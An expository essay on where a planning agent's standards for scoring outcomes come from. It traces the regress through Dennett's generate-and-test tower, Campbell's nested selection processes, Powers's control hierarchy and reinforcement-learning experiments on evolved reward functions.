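# The regress of selection criteria: where a planning agent's standards for judging outcomes come from

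## The evaluator inside a planner and the question of its origin

A planning agent chooses what to do by predicting the results of several actions and comparing the predictions. For example, someone might picture two routes home and take the drier one. Comparing results requires a standard, and that standard has to come from somewhere. If the agent adopted it because it seemed better than other standards, then the agent judged them by an earlier standard, and the same question arises about that one. This repeating question is the regress of selection criteria. Versions of it appear in philosophy, evolutionary biology, psychology and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward.

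A planner has an *internal simulator*, also called a world model, which predicts what would happen if the agent took an action, and an *evaluator*, which scores outcomes. The *selection criterion* is the standard behind the score. The term applies whatever the mechanism, which might be an inborn reflex of disgust or a principle that a person could put into words.

### Planning in four steps

Suppose a hungry rat stands on one bank of a river, and a pile of fallen fruit lies on the other. If the rat plans, it does four things:

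1. It proposes actions: swim across, walk upstream and cross on a log, or stay.
2. It simulates each action and arrives at a predicted outcome.
3. It scores the predicted outcomes.
4. It performs the action whose outcome scored highest.

As a formula:

chosen action = the a in A that maximises U(sim(s, a))

Here s is the present situation, including the height of the water and the emptiness of the rat's stomach. A is the set of proposed actions, and a is any one of them. sim(s, a) is the outcome the simulator predicts if the rat does a in situation s. U is the evaluator, a function that gives each outcome a numerical score. When the rat cannot be sure what will happen, the simulator produces several outcomes with probabilities, and the planner averages their scores, weighted by probability. Real plans also involve more than one move. *Concepts as plug & play devices* describes planning as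 computing over chains of states and actions to find which action now is likely to produce the most reward in the long run. The formula still holds if an "outcome" is a whole chain.

The numbers can represent the strength of an agent's preferences and need not measure pleasure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to do this with a utility function. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so doubling every score or adding five to each changes no decision.

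In the table below, the rat has one simulator and three different evaluators. The scores are invented. The whole pile scores 10 points on the food criterion, and drowning scores −80 on the danger criterion.

| Action | Predicted outcome | Food only | Danger only | Both added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swim | Whole pile nine times in ten, drowning once in ten | 9 | −8 | 1 |
| Cross on the log | Half the pile, slight risk of injury | 5 | −1 | 4 |
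| Stay | No fruit, no danger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three rats that predict the same outcomes can still act differently because they score those outcomes differently. A rat that scores only food swims, one that scores only danger stays where it is, and one that adds the two scores takes the log.

Even a perfectly accurate simulator does not determine which action the planner chooses. Without a U, the planner has nothing to maximize. For any action whose outcome differs from the others, we can define a U that assigns 1 to that outcome and 0 to every other, and the planner will then choose that action.

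Even if a complete simulator also predicted how satisfied the rat would feel after eating, that prediction could not serve as a score by itself. It is one more fact about the outcome, and it affects the choice only if the rat has an evaluator that favours outcomes containing satisfaction.

A planner's simulator depends more on its evaluator than the evaluator depends on the simulator. The philosopher David Spurrett argues in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that states which rank actions could have evolved before states which represent the world. His evidence is model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts the value of each action from reward alone and never builds a model of what leads to what. He cautions that some systems classed as model-free are given a good deal of information about their world without having to work it out, as when a chess learner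 receives the exact state of the board. Still, an agent can get some things done by ranking actions without a simulator, and nobody has a comparable account of how a simulator could have been useful to an agent that ranked nothing.

Some behaviour needs neither part. In *Affording Affordances*, Spurrett describes a giant sea slug that eats almost any animal matter but not its own eggs. While it lays, its body releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. The slug doesn't represent eating its eggs as bad, and while laying it also misses any other food within reach. Spurrett also reports experiments in which Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover made rats choose between electrical stimulation of the brain and doses of sugar solution, sometimes with both on one lever. Unlike the slug, the rats took account of the alternative, in this case what the other lever would have delivered. Shizgal and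 Conover concluded that the brain must put all competing goods on a single scale, as U does in the formula. Spurrett makes only the weaker claim that a common scale makes efficient choice possible.

The river rat is assumed to be a planner, but whether real rats plan in the full four-step sense is harder to show. Rodents in a maze sometimes pause at a junction and turn their heads back and forth. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution*, they do this mostly when the decision is hard, and stop once a simple rule such as "always turn left" will do. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* describes such lookahead as a two-step process in which the rat's brain predicts an outcome and then evaluates it in light of the animal's current motivation. It acknowledges, however, that little is known about how expectations become linked to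 particular actions. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* notes that other strategies, such as repeating the previous choice, often produce behaviour that looks just like planning.

### Planning among other ways of selecting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, placed planning on the third floor of a "Tower of Generate-and-Test", which sorts creatures by how they try out behaviour and discard the failures. Darwinian creatures live on the ground floor, where variants arise blindly and the environment removes the bad ones. For example, rats born with an urge to leap into any river tend to drown, so fewer rats in the next generation have the urge. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn by doing. If a Skinnerian rat tries swimming and finds fruit, an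 inborn "reinforcer" makes it more likely to swim again, but the first try may kill it. Popperian creatures, on the third floor, are named after the philosopher Karl Popper. They first try out behaviour internally, which in Popper's phrase "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The next floor holds Gregorian creatures, which borrow words and other thinking tools from their culture.

Dennett called this scheme outrageously oversimplified when he proposed it, and he later still presented it as an idealisation that marks a few landmark differences (Dennett, 2018). The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, keeps the lower floors but treats them as nested, so that a Skinnerian creature is also a Darwinian one. Above them he finds a branching network of abilities instead of a single next step. He also inserts a kind of creature that Dennett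 left out, which learns only which events go together, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell preceded food. Such an animal is about as close as biology comes to a simulator with no evaluator, because it could predict events while being completely blind to reward, and its reaction to a prediction would depend on responses it already had.

Godfrey-Smith's main objection is that Dennett counts too many animals as Popperian. Dennett includes fish and even many invertebrates because they use information to filter their options before acting. Godfrey-Smith replies that Pavlovian learning would be enough to pass that test. He argues that trial and error has moved inside an animal only if the animal contains a "consequence-assessor" that tests imagined results. People have one, and he thinks some mammals and birds may too. The stricter definition is more useful here because only a creature that meets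 it has an evaluator of imagined outcomes whose origin needs explaining.

Dennett asked about Popperian creatures, "Where is the feedback to come from?" and answered that it comes from an inner environment that holds a great deal of information about the outer one. This explains the simulator but not the scoring, since an inner environment could match the river perfectly without ranking any of the three actions above the others. Dennett's *Kinds of Minds* (1996) partly explains the scoring. A creature can submit an option to what he calls the bodily tribunal, and if the thought of the act brings on nausea, vertigo or fear, the creature will probably reject it. The information behind the reaction may come from the genes or from the creature's own recent experience. The psychologist Donald Campbell called an internal test of this sort a vicarious selector, because it stands in for a slower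 or more wasteful test outside.

### Fitness, reward, value and goal

Four quantities are easy to run together when people say what an animal is "after".

*Fitness* is expected reproductive success. The rat's fitness depends on how many offspring a tendency to cross rivers can be expected to bring, and a rat standing on the bank cannot observe that number.

*Primary reward* is a signal, fixed before learning begins, that makes an agent more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* defines it as an outcome's approximate ability to restore the body's internal balance. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* calculates it as the body's distance from a set point before the outcome minus its distance afterwards, with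 each distance first passed through a function that may be nonlinear. In the simplest version, a rat that is 6 units of energy short and eats fruit worth 4 gets a reward of 6 − 2 = 4, while a rat already at its set point gets 0 − 4 = −4 from the same fruit.

*Learned value* is an estimate, based on experience, of how much primary reward will follow a situation. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan (2022) gives an example in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*. An animal in a starting state has a 0.3 probability of finding a morsel, which delivers a reward of 1 when it is digested some time later. The learned value of the starting state settles around 0.3, although the animal never receives a reward there. Similarly, a riverbank can acquire value for a rat that has often found fruit beyond it.

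A *goal* is a represented outcome that the agent plans to bring about, such as eating the fruit on the far side. An animal can have learned values but no goals if it moves towards good places without representing what it will find there.

An agent's utility can differ from its fitness. A rat that crosses the river may gain sugar but lose its litter. Schulz (2014) discusses a suggestion by several scholars that fitness in biology and utility in economics are fundamentally the same quantity, and tries to establish when the two can be connected. The planner's formula does not require U to measure fitness. U can be any quantity that the agent can compute or estimate.

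### The regress and its possible endings

A rat probably never picks its criteria, so a person makes a better example. A traveller reaches the same river and scores her options by danger alone. She adopted that rule after a friend drowned, because she wanted to live to see her children grow up. She has that wish without ever having weighed it against anything.

1. A planner scores imagined outcomes by some criterion, C0.
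2. Either someone judged C0 better than its alternatives, or C0 arose without such a judgement.
3. If someone judged C0 better, that judgement used a criterion, C1.
4. Either someone judged C1 better than its alternatives, or C1 arose without such a judgement. A judgement in its favour used a criterion, C2.
5. The same holds for C2, and for every further criterion that owes its place to a judgement.

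The series can go three ways. It can end at a criterion that was not chosen by any evaluation, like the traveller's wish. It can form a circle, in which she values caution because it protects her family and values family life partly because it makes her careful. Or it can go on without end, with each criterion depending on another. Ancient sceptics used the same three options against claims to knowledge, and philosophers now call them Agrippa's trilemma.

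The endless series fails to explain how an agent actually came by its criteria, at least if the agent had a beginning. A rat and its lineage have existed for a finite time, and each act of judging takes some of that time. The circle does little better. If caution shaped the traveller's view of family life and that view then reshaped her caution, the events still happened in sequence. An early version of one led to a version of the other, which led to a later version of the first. Some version came before any of this mutual adjustment, which leaves a criterion that was not selected through evaluation.

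In Dennett's tower, Skinnerian creatures begin life with such criteria, in the form of wired-in reinforcers. Dennett remarks in *Kinds of Minds* that a creature with its positive and negative reinforcement reversed would be doomed. Nobody has to compare the two kinds of wiring and prefer one, because the reversed creatures die and the others leave descendants. Fitness can be called the "criterion" in this process, but nothing adopted it. Reproduction affects the result only because lineages that fail to reproduce die out.

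Dennett (1975), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, also demanded this sort of ending from psychology. He argued that an explanation of intelligence must not rest on more intelligence, whether in a wise Creator or in clever little operators controlling the nervous system. A designer who picked the rat's criteria by judging them would raise the same difficulty, since the designer would have needed criteria too.

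### Where a criterion came from and whether it is a good one

A complete account of what caused a criterion can leave open whether the criterion is justified. The reversed reinforcers of Dennett's doomed creature, for example, came from its genes, and no one chose them. The same is true of its healthy cousin's reinforcers, so someone who knew only this about the two animals could not tell which was about to starve.

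*Kinds of Minds* describes two laboratory cases. Infants who have just learned to crawl refuse to go out over a sheet of strong glass with a visible drop beneath it, even when their mothers call them and even if they have never fallen. Rats that eat a new food and then receive an injection that makes them ill avoid the food afterwards. The infants' aversion comes from their ancestors' experience, and the rats' from their own. Both aversions are mistaken, because the glass and the food are safe, so knowing where an aversion came from does not make it correct. The mistake may lie in the simulator, which predicts a fall or an illness that will not come, rather than in the dislike of falls or illness, but the two are hard to separate neatly when the aversion arrives as a single surge of fear.

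A criterion's origin still matters, because coming from a process that usually produces serviceable criteria is some evidence in its favor. Dennett, for example, rates the body's reactions as better than a coin flip. The strength of this evidence depends on whether conditions have changed. *Evolution Within the Body* points out that natural selection adapts organisms to past environments, not necessarily to the present one. A taste for every sweet thing within reach served animals well where sugar was scarce, but it is less useful beside a rubbish heap full of pastry.

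The word "good" is also ambiguous. The rat's liking for sugar might be good for its fitness, for its health, or by the standard of whatever the rat now wants, and these can conflict. Deciding which one counts requires a criterion, and someone can ask what justifies that criterion. The argument from finite time does not help here, because reasons do not have to occur one after another. A circle of criteria that support each other, or even an endless series, could still be the structure of a justification, although neither could be the whole history of an agent. An unchosen criterion ends the history, but it is not justified merely because it came first.

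## Nested levels of selection, each supplying the next level's criteria

Wired-in reinforcers can end the regress for a simple learner, but many animals also use standards that no gene specifies. A rat might prefer one orchard to another although its ancestors never saw either. Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind the term "vicarious selector", placed both kinds of standard in a single series. In his theory, a slow selection process produces the criteria for a faster one, which may in turn produce the criteria for one that is faster still.

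### Blind variation and selective retention

Campbell set out the theory in 1960. He returned to it in a paper that the journal *Evolution and Cognition* published in 1997, the year after he died. It rests on three claims:

1. All real gains in the fit between a system and its environment depend on blind variation and selective retention.
2. Many processes take a shortcut past the full procedure, but these shortcuts are products of earlier blind variation and selective retention.
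3. Each shortcut also contains blind variation and selective retention in its own operation, at some level.

Variation is blind when successful variants arise in the same way as unsuccessful ones. Campbell argued that an explorer who could tell in advance which variant would work would only be using knowledge gained earlier. Campbell's procedure needs a source of variants, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving and reproducing the ones selected.

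Campbell considered vision the most important shortcut. A blind man can find a doorway by tapping along the wall with a cane, while a sighted man can see it from his chair. The sighted man can rely on this shortcut because natural selection weeded out eyes that were dangerously misleading. The third claim is harder to accept for vision, since it is unclear what the sighted man generates and discards. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, acknowledge that there is near consensus on such a model in immunology, less agreement about learning without vision, and least about vision.

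Campbell's 1974 essay *Evolutionary Epistemology* lists ten levels at which the procedure operates, from blind movement without memory, through habit, instinct and visually guided thought, to language and science. A criterion at one level is a trial at the next, where a slower and more basic test can reject it. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, describes this as a nested hierarchy in which a retained selector can itself vary. Campbell called the slower levels higher, so natural selection is at the top of his hierarchy but at the bottom of Dennett's tower.

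### How "sweet is good" gets from genes to a plan

Suppose rats differ slightly in how the nerves from their tongues connect to their brains. In a few rats, a sweet taste makes the animal more likely to repeat whatever it just did, and in the rest it has no effect. Where ripe fruit is a good source of energy, the rats rewarded by sweetness leave more offspring, and after many generations nearly every rat has their wiring.

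A young rat born with this wiring knows nothing about orchards. It wanders, and some of its routes end in sweet fruit. The taste makes the rat more likely to repeat the turns that led there, and the rat learns to value the orchard. When a flood later blocks the usual path, the rat imagines three ways round and takes the one that ends at the orchard.

| Process | What varies | What tests the variants | What remains |
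| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection, over generations | Wiring between tongue and brain | Which rats leave descendants | Sweet tastes reward the rat |
| Learning, over days | Routes the rat tries | Whether a sweet taste follows | The orchard has a high learned value |
| Planning, over seconds | Routes the rat imagines | The learned value of the place where each route ends | The route the rat takes |

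Whatever survives selection in one row supplies the criteria for selection in the row below. Mistakes also do less harm with each step down. Cziko's *Without Miracles* therefore treats thought in Campbell's scheme as a substitute form of trial and error.

Different errors need different processes to correct them. If someone fells the orchard, a few wasted visits will lower its learned value. But hungry rats will learn a maze to get saccharin, which tastes sweet to them and supplies no energy. Learning can't correct this error because it uses sweetness as its test, and only selection over generations could change that test. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, whom the editors of *Evolution and Cognition* quote in their preface to Campbell's paper, write that reward and punishment lead learning to favour useful behaviour "normally". They need that qualifier because sweetness works as a stand-in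 for energy only as long as the two occur together.

### An inner test without a clever tester

If a planner's evaluator were itself a clever judge, the planner's intelligence would remain unexplained. Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978), which reprints his essay on the law of effect, offers a way to avoid this. The law of effect is the principle that animals tend to repeat actions that brought a reward.

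Dennett begins with creatures whose inherited wiring determines everything they do. Then mutants appear whose wiring can change during their lives, which helps them only if the useful changes last. Inborn reinforcers preserve some of these changes, and only the mutants with useful reinforcers survive.

He then applies the same account one level further inside the animal. Some descendants have an "inner environment", a region of the brain that acts on potential behaviour before the animal performs it. Many of these regions are harmful or useless, but a few happen to strengthen mainly the behaviour that would have worked in the outer environment. The outer environment has then delegated part of its selective function to the inner one, "just as death had earlier delegated its selective function to pain".

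No step in this process requires insight. The inner environment is a mechanical sorter that responds to physical features of brain activity, so it works only if those features reliably correlate with what the activity would make the animal do. If the same pattern of firing led to swimming today and sleeping tomorrow, strengthening it would achieve nothing. Dennett draws the same lesson from computer programming, where a designer divides a clever component into less clever ones until each has only a trivial job, such as picking the larger of two numbers. An evaluator built from such parts contains no intelligent judge that still needs explaining.

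Dennett also argues that every learner needs a test of this sort. Learning gives a system a new design, and the information in that design must come from somewhere. If a programmer supplies all of it, the programmer did the designing. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the designing happened when the old design arose. Otherwise something arbitrary must have contributed, from inside the system or from outside. To improve more often than it would by chance, the system must reject some arbitrary contributions, and it can do that only with information it already holds. That information is a criterion, and we can ask whether it was learned or innate. According to Dennett, any successful answer will end in another process of generating and testing, which is natural selection if the criterion is innate.

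Dennett calls the argument intuitive and sketchy. It also fits poorly with learning procedures that follow a gradient, calculating the direction in which a small change would improve their score fastest instead of trying out variants. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, liken these procedures to Lamarck's view of evolution and consider them as viable as Darwinian ones. Dennett can accommodate them, because he allows the arbitrary element to be whatever input the learner happens to meet. Campbell's third claim is harder to reconcile with them, since a calculated step discards no variants. His second claim is less affected, because these procedures need a score and a rule for improving it, and we can still ask where those came from.

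Dennett suggests that learning can change the inner environment, so that an animal becomes better at learning. Hamidi and Deacon review proposals for how selection might do this within one brain. In a family of models called Darwinian neurodynamics, groups of neurons copy patterns of activity from their neighbours, with variations, and the patterns that produce better solutions spread. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that such patterns could encode movements or even reward functions, which would let an animal acquire new criteria by selection during its own life. They concede that these mechanisms remain hypothetical in real brains.

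### What makes one signal stand in for another

In the same issue of *Evolution and Cognition*, the philosophers W. D. Christensen and Cliff Hooker objected that Campbell never explained what "standing in" consists of. He needed an explanation by the 1990s because he no longer counted every adaptation as knowledge. He now reserved the word for vicarious processes, so a rat's eyesight qualified but the shape of its teeth did not. Yet selection shaped both, and both correlate with features of the rat's surroundings. Christensen and Hooker point out that a modern virus has been through as much selection as a scientist but has no organised system of inner stand-ins. A history of selection therefore cannot be all that distinguishes vicarious processes from other adaptations.

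They propose that a signal stands in for a condition when the system uses the signal to regulate its own activity in a way that suits the condition. A mosquito, for example, finds a host by flying up a gradient of carbon dioxide. The local gradient only has to steer the mosquito, so it doesn't need an accurate picture of the plume. They think selection theory could not have produced this answer, because it deals with how often variants occur and leaves out how the parts of a system work together. *The Organization of Knowledge* (1999) repeats the objection and proposes an enriched evolutionary epistemology centred on regulation.

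The objection exposes a gap in Campbell's definition. Selection explains why rats have receptors for sweetness, but the signal functions as a criterion because of what those receptors connect to. The objection does much less damage to his account of where criteria come from, because knowing how a signal functions as a criterion doesn't explain its origin.

### Powers's hierarchy of control

The control theorist William Powers described a mechanism organised in the way Christensen and Hooker ask for. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he modelled animals as stacks of control loops. Each loop compares a perception with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature.

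Suppose a rat is swimming towards a log while the current pushes it off course. One loop controls the angle between the rat's heading and the log, and its target is zero degrees. In a simple version, once the loop has settled:

perceived angle = G × (target − perceived angle) + disturbance

G is the gain, which measures how strongly the rat responds to an error. With a target of zero, the perceived angle equals the disturbance divided by 1 + G. If the current alone would turn the rat 20 degrees off course and G is 9, the rat ends up 2 degrees off.

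*Applying the Lessons of Bernard and Darwin* describes how an observer can use this difference to discover the target. The observer guesses which variable the subject is controlling, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the change, and applies the disturbance. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, as when the rat drifts 2 degrees instead of 20, the observer looks for whatever is opposing the disturbance.

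A higher loop, which controls the rat's distance from the log, sets the heading loop's target, and the heading loop in turn sets targets for the loops that control the position of the legs. Only the lowest loops act directly on muscles, while the others act by changing the targets of loops below them. In people, Powers placed principles such as honesty near the top. The hierarchy explains where every loop's standard comes from, except for those of the highest loops.

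Powers found the rest of the answer outside the stack. An animal inherits target values for what he called intrinsic variables, such as body temperature and blood chemistry. When one of these stays away from its target, a separate system starts making random changes to the control loops. The changes slow down as the error shrinks and stop when it is gone, so the animal keeps whatever arrangement it has at that point. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food in a similar way. It swims straight, then tumbles into a random new direction, and it tumbles less often while conditions are improving.

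The reorganising system varies the loops blindly and keeps whatever removes the error, as in Campbell's theory, so it doesn't need to identify why the animal was cold or which loop was at fault. The inherited targets determine what counts as an error. Temperature could stand in for survival in the sense that it controls when the changes start and stop. The evidence is uneven. Models of single loops closely reproduce people's hand movements when they track a moving target on a screen, but most of the support for random reorganisation comes from simulations.

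### Where the series of selectors stops

Powers's inherited targets and Dennett's inborn reinforcers both come from natural selection. This might seem to imply that natural selection also has a criterion, which something must have selected.

Bickhard and Campbell ask more generally how any process comes to satisfy a constraint when nothing forces it to. It could happen by luck, or something could have guided the process or aimed it beforehand. But aiming is an early form of guidance, and the guidance must itself have come from luck or from earlier selection. Luck is a poor explanation when the process satisfies the constraint regularly, so selection is the remaining explanation.

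Selection can begin without any guidance. In one of their examples, passing tyres scatter the gravel on a road in all directions, and the stones that land at the edge stay there because no tyre reaches them. The tyres have no bias towards the edge, and nothing compares a stone there with a stone in the middle. If each passing car has a 1% chance of knocking a given stone to the edge, the chance that the stone is still on the road after n cars is 0.99ⁿ, or about 0.7% after 500 cars. Out of 1,000 stones, roughly seven would remain.

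Natural selection adds reproduction. Suppose one rat in 1,000 finds sweetness rewarding, and rats with this trait leave 10% more descendants per generation than the others. The ratio of rats with the trait to rats without it grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so it goes from 1:999 to about 14:1 in 100 generations. The 10% figure is a biologist's summary of births and deaths, and the result would be the same if no one had calculated it.

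The regress arises for standards that something applies to choose between options, because such a standard has to get into the chooser somehow. Nothing applies persistence in this way, so the regress does not extend to it. An observer can still treat persistence as the final criterion when predicting which wiring will spread.

Hamidi and Deacon describe survival to reproductive age as a "minimal criterion", a single requirement that flight, vision and hearing all had to help organisms meet. Meeting it does not require the best possible design, so an inherited criterion such as "sweet is good" may be no better than it had to be. In simulated evolution, by contrast, a programmer decides what an organism must do to be copied. That decision reflects the programmer's own criteria, so the regress continues through a person before it reaches natural selection.

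Hamidi and Deacon also point out that natural selection requires things that maintain themselves and make copies, so it cannot explain how the first of these arose. They think that treating DNA or RNA as the original carrier of information leaves out the system that reads the molecule. They prefer theories in which metabolism came first, and they look to thermodynamics to explain how a living thing stays away from equilibrium, which for an organism means death. They consider such an explanation necessary for a theory of agency but far from sufficient for a theory of human agency.

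A candle flame, in an example from Bickhard and Campbell, helps to keep itself burning by staying hot, but it does not compare its temperature with anything. A flame that moved when its fuel ran low would need some signal that it was in danger of going out. Its own extinction could not be that signal, because no flame would be left to respond. Any system that adjusts how it maintains itself therefore needs a surrogate for its own success, and the earliest criteria may have begun as such surrogates. Chemistry and physics would have to explain how such a system first arose, and neither involves a standard that something had to choose.

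### Selectors that conflict

In the examples so far, each faster process has served a slower one, but Campbell believed that in human societies two selectors often work against each other. In the journal *Zygon*, he connected this conflict with the religious idea of an innate predilection to sin, which he translated as "aspects of human nature that are nonoptimal for complex social interdependence". He cited Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons", in which herders who each do the best for themselves ruin the pasture they share.

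In his 1975 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Campbell traced the conflict to competition within groups. Most worker ants leave no offspring, so they have little to gain by competing to reproduce. But people who cooperate are also reproductive rivals, so biological selection favours some selfishness. Societies that depend on cooperation have to counteract this selfishness, and Campbell thought that moral traditions evolved socially because they did so. He applied the same reasoning to science in *Evolution and Cognition*, where he credited the trust between scientists to fragile, culturally evolved social systems rather than to innate honesty.

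A tradition can also spread while its followers have fewer children. A celibate religious order, for example, lasts as long as it can recruit. A monk's standards therefore come from at least two processes, biological and cultural selection, and the slower biological process has not removed what the faster cultural one produced. The levels are therefore not neatly nested in humans. The psychologist Linnda Caporael, replying to Campbell in the same issue, thought he had overstated human selfishness. She argued that people cannot reliably survive or reproduce without a group, and that groups have become the interface between individuals and their habitat. If she is right, biological selection produced some of the concern for others that Campbell attributed to tradition.

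Even a criterion without any social element may have several sources, so finding one does not rule out others. Campbell called these sources co-selectors and gave the example of the shapes of sharks and killer whales. Hydrodynamics and the advantage of speed in hunting helped select both shapes, but each shape also depended on the body inherited from very different ancestors. Similarly, a taste for sugar may depend on both the energy in fruit and the receptors a species already had.

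### One ladder or several

The order of the levels raises a separate problem. Godfrey-Smith compares the lower levels of Dennett's tower with a 2013 survey of learning in invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Classical conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov's dogs showed, occurs in almost every major group of animals with a left and a right side. Even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, can do it. Instrumental learning, the trial-and-error kind that defines Skinnerian creatures, is patchier. Researchers have found it in bees, crabs and crickets but have not reported it in spiders or wasps.

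On this evidence, every animal with instrumental learning also has classical conditioning, as expected if the levels form a tower. But Godfrey-Smith thinks the gaps suggest that instrumental learning evolved several times. He is cautious about this because the failure to find an ability may only mean that nobody ran the right experiment. The two kinds of learning are also hard to tell apart. For example, sea anemones become less bold after losing a fight, but it is unclear whether they have learned anything about the results of fighting.

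Campbell's theory doesn't require a single ladder, because each criterion needs an earlier source, but that source can differ between lineages. Giving up the single ladder does affect what we can infer from one animal about another. If learning from reward arose separately in the ancestors of bees and of rats, natural selection had to determine what counted as a reward separately in each lineage. Both animals will work for sugar, but this would then be weak evidence that they inherited the preference from a common ancestor, because sugar is a useful energy source for both.

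## Inherited criteria: what evolution builds in instead of fitness

Bees and rats will work for sugar but not for descendants as such, even though lineages last only by leaving descendants. If an animal inherited an evaluator that scored each plan by the descendants it would bring, the animal would have to know how eating a particular fruit or crossing a particular river affects its reproductive success, and its own life contains almost no evidence about that.

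The little evidence an animal gets about its fitness comes too late. A young rat makes thousands of choices before its first litter, and the litter doesn't show which of them helped. An early death greatly reduces a rat's fitness, but the rat can't learn from it.

The evidence is also too scarce. Suppose that rats which eat a certain root raise 2.2 surviving young on average, that other rats raise 2.0, and that the standard deviation in both groups is 2. Each rat gets only one total for its whole life, which is too little data to detect a difference of 0.2 amid that much variation. Someone comparing the diets would need about 800 lifetimes of each, which a lineage can supply, before the difference was twice its standard error.

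*Learning and evolution* describes the same contrast in terms of feedback. Natural selection acts on one number per individual, its count of offspring. A living animal constantly receives information through its senses, but this information indicates only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. Evolution may be able to turn some of this information into internal reinforcement signals, as it did with sweetness.

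Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that, because of the regress, learning cannot supply all of these signals. At least one "motivation system", their term for whatever evaluates how an animal's actions affect its fitness, must be innate.

A programmer can get around the shortage of evidence. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes to reward simulated agents directly for the survival of their genes. At every time step, an agent would receive a reward for each related genotype still alive, equal to that genotype's similarity to its own. This is possible because the computer can count every agent and compare their genes, which a rat cannot do.

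### The optimal reward for a given learner

If fitness itself is unavailable, what should an animal inherit in its place? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated this as a search problem. Take a learning agent and give it some reward function, a rule that assigns a primary reward to each situation. Place the agent in a randomly chosen environment, let it learn for a lifetime, and record its fitness at the end. Repeat this in many environments and take the average. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

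r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

R is the set of reward functions the agent could have. h is the full history of one agent's life as it learns from r in one environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is the average over environments and lives.

The search for the optimal reward, r*, plays the role of natural selection in Campbell's series. It runs across many lifetimes and can pick up what all the environments have in common, while each agent learns only about its own. The optimal reward depends on the learner as well as the environment, so two species with different brains could need different rewards in the same forest.

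R includes the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness rises. The optimal reward in R therefore produces at least as much expected fitness as the fitness-based reward. Experiments have to test whether another reward can do better.

### A reward for water that earns no fitness

The first experiment takes place on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner holds food that never runs out, and another holds water. Each time the agent eats, it stops being hungry for one step and its fitness rises by one. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The locations of food and water differ between environments but stay the same throughout a life of 75,000 steps.

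The agents use Q-learning, a model-free method. For each action in each situation, a Q-learner keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow, and it adjusts the estimate after every step. The reward functions could depend only on hunger and thirst, so each one consists of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 of them. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
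| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A fitness-based reward gives the thirsty and non-thirsty states in each row the same number, because thirst does not directly change fitness. Many candidates beat the best fitness-based reward, and all that did so penalised thirst. The penalty is the difference between the rewards for the two hungry states, −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04. Fitness peaked at about this value and was sensitive to changes in it. Some rewards with other penalties kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents ate too rarely.

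Without the penalty, a Q-learner could still learn that water is useful if it had unlimited time. But a drink would lead to reward only if the agent reached the food before becoming thirsty again. If the walk takes ten steps, the chance of that is about 35% (0.9¹⁰), and the agent has to learn the value of drinking from these occasional successes. With the penalty, drinking raises the agent's reward immediately. The inherited reward already encodes that drinking helps, which is true in every environment, so the agent has to learn only where the water is.

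The negative rewards also encourage exploration. An agent's estimates start close to zero, so if every hungry step brings a small negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it has not. The simplest fitness-based rewards give zero for hunger and so lack this effect, which is presumably why they did very badly.

Agents are so seldom fed, whether thirsty or not, that Singh and colleagues left those states out when they calculated the penalty. The bottom row of the table seems to show that a fed agent would rather be thirsty, but its values shouldn't be read directly as the agent's "tastes."

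A better reward was possible. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small programs that calculated rewards for agents in the same world, and kept the programs whose agents ate most. Using the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, the evolved rewards outperformed the best reward from the exhaustive search, which had tried only a coarse set of values.

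### A reward for opening empty boxes

The second experiment replaces the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it then. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step.

In one condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so agents could not gain fitness during that half of their lives. The best of 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes. A hungry agent normally received −0.05, but only −0.01 when one of the boxes was half-open. Agents with this reward spent the foodless half learning to find and open the boxes, so they were ready to eat when food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

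The first half of such a life would look like play to an observer. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review evidence that real animals have inborn rewards of this kind. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and they will cross electrified grids to explore. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window.

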